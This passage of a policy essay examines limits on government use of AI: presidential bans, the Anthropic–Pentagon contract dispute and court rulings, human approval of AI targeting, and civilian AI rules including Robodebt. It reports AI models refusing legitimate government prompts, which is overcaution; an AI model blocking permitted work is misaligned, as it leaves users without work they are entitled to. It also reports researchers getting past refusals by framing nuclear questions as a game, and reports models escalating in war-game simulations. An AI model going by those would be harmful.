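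Unlike the wiretapping, most of these operations were public, and the government defended them openly. Still, officials felt some pressure to deny trying to kill a particular leader. In 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney fired the Air Force's chief of staff for discussing plans to target Saddam Hussein. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, later admitted that American forces had bombed every place Saddam might have been. In 2026 Trump celebrated Khamenei's death on social media. The ban's wording remains, but presidents no longer seem embarrassed to act against its purpose.

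A statute might not have prevented Khamenei's killing either. The Church Committee's proposal would have lifted the ban on assassination during declared wars and hostilities covered by the War Powers Resolution, and it left the president an option for extreme emergencies. But it would have required the president to tell Congress about a killing that appeared to break the law, and would have exposed the people involved to prosecution if a court rejected the excuse. The closest existing statute makes it a crime to murder a head of state who is outside his own country, so it did not cover Khamenei, who was in Iran.

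### What three cases can show

Three cases cannot establish that statutes generally work better than executive orders. The interrogation and surveillance cases are not independent, since both programs began in the same emergency under the same president, and Yoo worked on the legal advice for both. All three cases are also well known because someone exposed them. The sample leaves out statutes that officials quietly obeyed and violations that nobody discovered, so it could make statutes look either weaker or stronger than they are.

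Comparing the three with one another is also risky. The interrogation statute may look strong because the CIA had already abandoned the forbidden methods, while the assassination ban may look weak because presidents have had more reasons to kill foreign enemies than to waterboard prisoners. Changes within a single case are somewhat better evidence. FISA's relevant text was the same in 2004 as in 2001, but parts of the surveillance program ended once more lawyers could read the opinions behind it and senior officials threatened to resign. This suggests that access to legal opinions within the government can matter as much as the wording of the law, although different lawyers might have accepted Yoo's reasoning.

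None of the cases involved AI, and AI could make violations harder to recognize. An interrogator can check the manual to see whether a method is allowed, but an officer using a targeting model may not know that a software update has changed how it ranks people, or that a use the lawyers approved last month no longer meets their conditions.

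## Limits that AI companies set in government contracts

A company that sells an AI model to the military can forbid some uses of it without waiting for Congress or the president to act. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Two federal courts have since ruled on that decision, one for Anthropic and one for the Pentagon.

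### How a supplier can limit a government

AI companies usually set limits through a usage policy, a list of forbidden uses that the customer accepts as part of the contract. Generally, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so a person whom the military surveilled in violation of the policy would usually have no claim. The company could sue or end the contract, but only if it learned of the violation. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin wrote that Anthropic cannot see what Pentagon users ask Claude and that its policy for them is "a purely contractual limit". The Pentagon also used Claude through the platforms of other contractors, which had accepted the policy. Anthropic might therefore have to pursue a breach through a business partner that wanted to keep the Pentagon as a customer.

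A company can instead train the model to refuse certain requests. This works even if the company never learns of a request, but it can block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before deployment. After deployment, Anthropic cannot alter or shut down the model, so it could add refusals only in a new model, which the Pentagon could reject.

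Finally, a company can decide on its own not to sell or renew, but the government can buy from a competitor. The government may also be able to force a sale through the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. A company can also drop any of these limits as easily as a president can revoke an executive order.

### The break between Anthropic and the Pentagon

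In July 2025 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon was already using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, under a policy looser than the commercial one. The policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these restrictions as a danger at the time. It had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

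That fall, while discussing a wider deployment, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Hegseth's memo of January 9, 2026, then made "any lawful use" a required term in all the department's AI contracts.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each refusal in his emails to Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Better models would weaken the objection to autonomous weapons but make the surveillance problem worse.

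Michael worried about who would decide in an emergency. By his account, Anthropic's executives said at a meeting on December 4, 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it.

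Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

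At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

On March 3, Hegseth issued two formal designations, one under section 3252 of title 10, a defense procurement law from 2010, and the other under section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain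 Risk* (2026).

### The two rulings

Anthropic challenged the first designation in a California court and the second directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the 2018 act sends such challenges to the D.C. Circuit. In the California case, Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26. The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second designation on April 8. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war.

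The final rulings came a month apart. The table is based on Lin's order and the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Key words | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
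| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Chance to respond | The Constitution required one before the designation | One afterward was enough |
| Milder measures | Hegseth did not properly consider them | He could choose a "clean break" |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

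Lin found little support for the first designation, whose whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decision. Michael warned in the memo that Anthropic could disable or change Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic had no such access, so the government later retreated from that claim and argued instead that the company might sabotage a future version. Lin answered that many technology suppliers could in theory do the same, and that Anthropic's public criticism set it apart. She thought the government's behavior showed that it did not really fear sabotage, because Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national defense and officials were still discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model it offered for cybersecurity.

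The designation also broke procedural rules. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, supplied it instead. Section 3252 requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters without that explanation. The committees did not ask for more, but the omission counted against him in court. A duty to report to Congress can therefore have some force even when Congress does not act on the report, if someone else can sue.

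In her order, Lin also ruled against Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott. The government conceded that no statute supported the boycott. But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he read "manipulate" to cover a company that openly trains its product to refuse tasks, so the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute. According to Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more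 than once blocked tasks for government users. Katsas concluded that the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage".

On free speech, Katsas relied on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon gave it a contract anyway. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. It acted only when the talks failed, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

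That timeline explains well why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude. It explains less well why Trump and Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from civilian agencies and private customers, but only Judge Lin, not the D.C. Circuit, had those measures to review. The courts do contradict each other on the Pentagon's motive and on whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first.

Lin also stressed that Anthropic cannot change a model the Pentagon has already deployed, while Katsas worried that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". Both can be true, because Anthropic could train new refusals into its next model. The Pentagon's own testing reduces the risk of unexpected refusals, but it cannot cover every situation in a war.

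Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" requires subversion or deception, because it should be read in light of the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She wrote that a contractor that disliked a term would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The National Law Review adds that the majority's reading could apply to any software company that can push an update or cut off a customer for not paying. The secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary for national security, but the majority deferred heavily to Hegseth on that point.

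On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court did not appear to have decided by early December. Michael said on November 20 that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

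### Terms for other suppliers

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. On the day of the break, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". He runs a competing company and had just lost the customer, so his opinion is weak evidence about how well OpenAI's safeguards work. Some OpenAI and Google employees sided with Anthropic in court in their personal capacities.

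A supplier's public usage policy is a poor guide to what the military may do with its models, because the limits depend on the wording of the government contract. Anthropic's public policy was stricter than the one it gave the Pentagon, and any other company can negotiate a similar exception. In his January memo, Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" wording in these contracts.

The Pentagon's quick replacement of Anthropic shows the main weakness of limits set by one supplier. Anthropic may have kept Claude out of some weapons, but the Pentagon could still build them with another company's model. Every capable supplier would have to refuse to prevent that, and each would know that a rival could take the contract. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes refusal even more costly, because a company now risks losing business with other defense contractors as well as with the Pentagon. Even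 a complete victory in court would only protect Anthropic from punishment, and would not require the Pentagon to accept the two prohibitions.

### Vendors or the law

The Pentagon argues that decisions about war belong to people whom voters can remove. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, and Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary must balance the risks. The objection applies even if Anthropic's two prohibitions are wise, because another company could use the same power to forbid strikes on a country where it does business, and the public would have no say. Commanders also need to know what their tools will do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticized Lin for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. If ten suppliers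 had ten different policies, an officer might have to check which model was running before giving an order. NSPM-11 later took a similar position against vendor control.

The objection to allowing "any lawful use" is that the phrase restricts very little where Congress has not legislated. No statute sets a standard of human judgment for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own standard. The law of war still applies, but it does not require a person to approve each target.

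The gap in surveillance law would matter if, for example, an analyst asked a model to combine purchased location data, social media posts and public records into a list of everyone who regularly attends protests in a city. The government may be able to obtain each of these sources without a warrant. In the past, the work of combining them limited how many people it could profile, but a model removes most of that work. The executive's own lawyers would be the first to decide whether the result is lawful, as they were with the wiretapping after September 11.

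Both arguments support legislation by Congress. If law rather than vendors should set the limits, Congress has to write them into law, and if existing law has not kept up with AI, a company's usage policy is at best a temporary substitute for a new law. A statute would also avoid the problem of competing suppliers, because a ban would apply to every model the Pentagon buys, and an "any lawful use" clause would exclude the banned use without renegotiation. Senator Slotkin's bill would restrict both uses that Anthropic refused, and the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee has accepted limits in both areas.

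People who agree that Congress should decide may still disagree about what it should decide. An official who wants AI to be available for "every lawful purpose" may be satisfied with current law. Congress could still settle the narrower dispute between Katsas and Henderson by amending the 2018 act. The amendment could require suppliers to disclose every refusal they have deliberately trained into a model, and state that a disclosed restriction is not "manipulation". The Pentagon could then reject a model that did not suit it, and the supplier would lose the sale without being treated as a national security threat.

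## Human approval of AI-generated targets and recommendations

Most of the limits proposed so far, including Anthropic's, let software recommend targets as long as a person makes the decision. Human approval prevents mistakes only if the approving officer can recognize a bad recommendation and is free to reject it. Experiments on how often people accept bad advice from a machine have had mixed results. A detailed but unofficial account from the war with Iran describes how human review failed before the strike on the girls' school.

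### What the approving officer needs

Suppose targeting software labels a building as an enemy command post and sends the proposed target to an officer for approval. The officer needs enough time to examine the evidence behind the label. Checking a tank in open desert may take seconds, but checking a building in a town may require someone to compare months of images.

The officer also needs information that did not come through the software. Beyer's bill partly addresses this by requiring a second source. AI-enabled workflows also determine which options reach a commander, a related problem that Talbert describes in *The Triage Trap* (2026). An officer who sees five highlighted buildings can reject all five but may never learn of a better target that the software ranked sixth.

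Officers may face consequences for rejecting a recommendation even when they have formal authority to do so. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), a former senior military official says pressure for new targets grows about two weeks into a war, as the prepared list runs down. An officer who rejects one recommendation in ten at that point needs a commander who does not treat each rejection as a delay.

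The last requirement is knowing when the software tends to be wrong, which an average accuracy figure does not show. The Pentagon's main targeting software is Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, but its accuracy fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. An officer who knew only the 60 percent figure would have trusted the software far too much in those conditions. Maven has probably improved since then.

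### What the experiments found

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgment.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested both in an experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as well tested.

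People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most, changing their answer after AI advice 25 percent of the time. The rate was about 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 percent for those with the most.

These figures include people who corrected a mistake after good advice, so they are not error rates. Participants also had good reason to accept help, because on average they got 2.65 of five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing.

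In May 2025 the researchers ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets' results on the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide, with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. Across all these rounds, including those where the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 percent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 percent. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the comparison group.

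Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot prove it. The cadets got 77 percent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public, although the gap in automation bias remained after the researchers controlled for this. The groups may also have differed in their experience with chatbots, because the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used one.

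Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. This probably overstates how much people distrusted the AI. The calculation uses 516 cadet rounds, close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include many in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer and the cadet had nothing to change.

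For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross created a more realistic setting by building a replica of a military targeting system and testing it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the gap. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says the team found no automation bias but warns against relying too much on a single study. The comparison measures which source participants preferred, so it does not show how many bad strikes they would have stopped, and a participant could distrust the software and still approve too many strikes.

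*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite tendency. Participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians under uncertainty, and they reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed, even though its disagreement was random and contained no information. The West Point cadets could check the advice for themselves. This plausibly explains their better result and supports giving officers an independent source, though the participants and tasks differed in other ways too.

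Requiring software to explain its recommendations may help less than it seems, because a fluent explanation can make a wrong recommendation more convincing. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports a non-military experiment in which participants could tell good advice from bad, but not well. They switched to the AI's answer in 48 percent of cases when it was right and 34 percent when it was wrong.

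Adding a second reviewer may not solve the problem either. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes research on flight crews who received wrong automated cues. These crews followed the wrong cues more often than crews with a paper checklist did, and they talked less with one another before deciding.

### Two hundred recommendations in a shift

In the aircraft experiments each person judged ten test cases, while a targeting officer may have to judge hundreds. Suppose a hypothetical officer reviews 200 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, and 5 percent of them, or ten, are wrong. With no breaks, the officer has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each. An officer who catches 90 percent of the errors approves one wrong recommendation per shift, and an officer who catches half approves five.

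| Recommendations per shift | Time for each | Wrong | Errors passed if officer catches 90% | Errors passed if officer catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 min | 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 200 | 2 min 24 s | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 400 | 1 min 12 s | 20 | 2 | 10 |

Reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of errors as the pace rises. If doubling the workload from 200 to 400 cut that share from 90 to 50 percent, the number of errors they approved would rise from one to ten.

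If ten of the 200 recommendations were wrong, one would appear about every 48 minutes, after about 19 correct ones. Staying alert under those conditions is hard. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. More accurate software can still reduce the number of errors that are approved. If the error rate fell to 1 percent, an officer who missed both wrong recommendations would approve fewer errors than one who caught half of the original ten.

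A rule requiring ten minutes for each case would give officers more time, but 200 cases would take more than 33 hours. The unit would need five officers instead of one, so the software would save much less labor than intended.

### Gaza and Iran

Israel used two AI systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to search data on suspected combatants and recommend targets. How carefully people reviewed Lavender's output is disputed. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), puts the number of targets at more than 37,000 in the early weeks of the war and says many operators reportedly approved a target in as little as 20 seconds.

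Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to review each target were likely wrong, citing a later Washington Post investigation. They believe Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target its commanders required. If so, slower review might have changed little, because a careful officer applying a loose standard would still approve most of the targets Lavender listed.

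American officials have described Maven's functions more openly. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield in Iran. Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and generated attack plans, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Small Wars Journal cites a New Yorker report that a user needed four clicks to go from identifying a target to destroying it.

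The speed comes partly from using fewer people. Before the war, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to research cited by Kahn and colleagues. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning has built-in checks because it involves many planners with different expertise. Such a large staff cut removes many people who might notice a mistake, even if the final approval step remains.

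On February 28, 2026, American forces mistakenly hit a girls' school in the town of Minab with two Tomahawk missiles, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from a neighboring military compound by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a soccer field and painted playground markings, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

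The explanation of how the school became a target comes mainly from unnamed officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. They told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming attack, with more than 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours, left less time to finalize targets (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Some analysts had noticed the changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not feed the main targeting database, which still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility.

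Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds details from the same investigation. Maven helped staff do hours of work on target lists in minutes, and some staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm teams, and nobody from them reviewed the site. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

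If this account is correct, the staff lacked time and did not see information that would have contradicted the database. They also misunderstood what the software did and took the absence of a warning as a sign that the target was sound. Psychologists call this an error of omission. The aircraft experiments could not measure such errors because they tested only whether people followed wrong advice.

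In March, Semafor published *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The headline fits the later account, because people had failed to correct the database and no public evidence shows that AI chose the school. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that humans kept the final decision on what to attack. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that people had neglected a database while others built "a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". A law that required only human approval might therefore not have protected the children in Minab.

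Publishing the inquiry's report would help settle how much the reliance on Maven mattered. In October, Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until at least after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The report did not appear to be public by early December. The House draft of the FY2027 defense act would require the Pentagon to give it to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it.

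### Language models in war games

Staff could also ask a general-purpose model what to do in a crisis, and researchers have used simulated conflicts to see what such models recommend. In January 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published a simulation in which models including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2 controlled eight imaginary countries. All the models escalated to some degree, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, but Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026) tested newer frontier models in simulated nuclear crises and reported sophisticated reasoning. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) extends such tests to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

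Another paper from August, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026), tested nine models, including a version of Claude Sonnet, in a game where two fictional countries compete for a resource. Each round, each country chooses a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch. The researchers fixed the earlier moves and changed only the language of the game. The title suggests that the models were less inclined to recommend a launch in Japanese.

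Only one side in this game had nuclear weapons, and using them won the game. The researchers deliberately made launching the optimal move, so a launch is not evidence of bad judgment. They also presented the task as an academic board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. A model may therefore behave differently when a staff officer describes a real crisis.

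None of this shows what a military staff would do with the advice. In a real crisis, advisers argue with one another, have access to secret intelligence and know that people will die if they are wrong. They might dismiss a model's proposal at once or, when tired, give it too much weight. Testing this would require giving the model's advice to experienced officers and comparing their decisions with those of a similar group without it. The effect of language is still a useful warning, because an officer who reads a recommendation in English has no way of knowing whether the same facts in Japanese would have produced a different one.

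### The case for machine assistance

Supporters of AI in targeting can point out that people make terrible mistakes without it. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The 2021 drone strike in Kabul was also a human error.

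Accidents have also happened when the software was wrong. Horowitz and Kahn describe two in 2003 that killed three people. Patriot missile systems misidentified aircraft, and the military's established practice favored the automatic settings. Together these cases support having people and software check each other, but they do not show which should prevail when the two disagree.

Minab is also an argument for more automation. Comparing thousands of database entries with recent images is tedious, but software could do it before every strike, and the school had been visible in satellite images for years. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the function had already found some anomalies. That is promising, but the source is anonymous and gave no count of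 errors found or missed.

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* raises the possibility that AI could also free officers from routine work and let them spend more time on legal questions. That depends on how commanders use the time saved. In the first days of the Iran war, they seem to have used it to hit more targets.

There is still little evidence that military AI reduces civilian deaths in practice. Shereshevsky considers it plausible that AI could help armies distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones, but he calls for research into how these systems affect decisions. He is more concerned about the number of targets AI can generate. In his example, a human-led process might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. If AI halved the civilian deaths per strike but led an army to carry out ten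 times as many strikes, five times as many civilians would die, possibly without any violation of the law.

The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back because they could not find or strike everything. Shereshevsky and the law professor Yuval Shany suggest replacing some of that lost restraint with stricter rules for AI-assisted strikes. One option is to presume that a strike is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, and another is to allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Either rule would give an approving officer a firmer reason to refuse. But states would have to agree on what makes a target valuable, and Shereshevsky acknowledges that a fixed threshold could encourage the defending side to place its forces among civilians.

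## AI decisions on benefits, borders and policing

Governments also use software to pick out suspicious benefit claims, screen travelers and identify suspects. They limit these uses with the same kinds of instruments they apply to weapons. But the person affected usually survives the decision, often learns of it and can sometimes take the government to court.

### The budget office's rules for high-impact AI

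The main American rule for civilian agencies is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (April 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, issued it to replace the Biden administration's version. Congress required the office to issue such a memorandum but let it decide most of the content.

AI is "high-impact" under M-25-21 if its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. A use can qualify even if a person makes the final decision. The memorandum presumes that some uses are high-impact, including detecting benefit fraud, identifying criminal suspects and assessing the risk posed by foreigners who want to enter the country.

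Agencies must take seven steps for each high-impact use. They must test the system before deployment and write an impact assessment, which must be reviewed by someone who did not help develop the system. They must then monitor the system, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. People affected must have access to a timely human review and an appeal "when appropriate", and users and the public must be able to give feedback. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document these steps or stop using the AI.

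An agency's chief AI officer can waive a step by finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify the waiver every year, report it to the budget office within 30 days and publish a summary. Small, temporary pilot programs must follow the steps only where practicable. An agency can also decide that a use on the presumed high-impact list is not high-impact.

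The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the seven steps. Its list of presumed high-impact uses includes attacks that could seriously injure people, but weapons and military command systems are generally national security systems. For those, the memorandum refers agencies to policies such as Directive 3000.09. M-25-21 also creates no rights for the public, so a person who loses a benefit probably could not sue just because the agency skipped its impact assessment.

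The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which handles border control and immigration enforcement, has made heavy use of this flexibility. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* reported that the department had more than 200 AI uses in January 2026. Law enforcement was the most common purpose, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The department did not publish its safeguards for high-impact uses until months after the April deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that Customs and Border Protection had downgraded an identity tool for travelers without giving a reason and had erased the risk information it published earlier. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had moved a license-plate tracking tool back to pilot status, even though it had been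 operating since September 2025.

These changes do not prove that the agencies broke the rules, since a downgrade can be correct. Outsiders noticed the changes only because DHS has to publish an inventory of its AI uses. Trump created the inventories by executive order in 2020 and Congress later wrote them into law, a small example of successful codification. The Defense Department does not have to inventory its individual uses, so outsiders cannot make the same comparison for targeting software.

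### Homeland Security's new waiver

DHS also has an internal rule, Directive 139-08. The first version, from the last week of the Biden administration, listed prohibited uses of AI, according to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*. A revision took effect in September 2026. The table draws on that article, FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* and MeriTalk.

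| | January 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waivers | No such provision | Chief AI officer may waive "any requirement", "including prohibited uses" |
| AI as the sole basis for arrests, searches or benefit denials | Prohibited | Prohibited, but support such as translation does not count |
| Improper large-scale surveillance | Prohibited | Prohibited, with minimal changes |
| When human oversight is mandatory | AI that affects safety or rights, or that DHS uses for significant or final decisions | High-impact AI |
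| Chief privacy officer's task | Ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections | Ensure that AI "complies" with them |

A waiver must be consistent with the law and with governmentwide policy, so the chief AI officer cannot authorize illegal discrimination or exempt DHS from M-25-21. But M-25-21 does not list prohibited uses. The ban on denying a benefit solely because of an AI output comes from the DHS directive, and the officer can now waive it. The directive also covers the department's intelligence offices and national security systems, where M-25-21 would not limit a waiver.

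The officer must document the reasons for each waiver. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public and no expiration date. As written, the DHS waiver clause is looser than the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, which allows a waiver only of the senior review and now requires notice to Congress. The clause adds little to the power of DHS leaders, who could always rewrite the department's own directive, but it does let them exempt one program without changing the published ban.

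The clause could soon matter because in September ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people and identify potentially criminal behavior in advance. ICE told FedScoop that it would check any AI used under the contract against the directive.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia used an automated process, which became known as Robodebt, to claim that it had overpaid welfare recipients. The process relied on *income averaging*. The computer spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each two-week benefit period.

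Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, or A$26,000, then loses the job. For the other 13 fortnights they earn nothing and correctly claim a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, or A$1,000 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, the person appears to have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. The computer therefore calculates a debt of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, although the person owes nothing.

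Robodebt's income averaging worked only for people with steady earnings. An expert witness wrote in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, that it was especially unsuitable for students and people without standard full-time hours. It was also unlawful, because entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which an annual average does not prove. Yet recipients had to disprove the debts, some of which dated back to 2010, and many no longer had their payslips.

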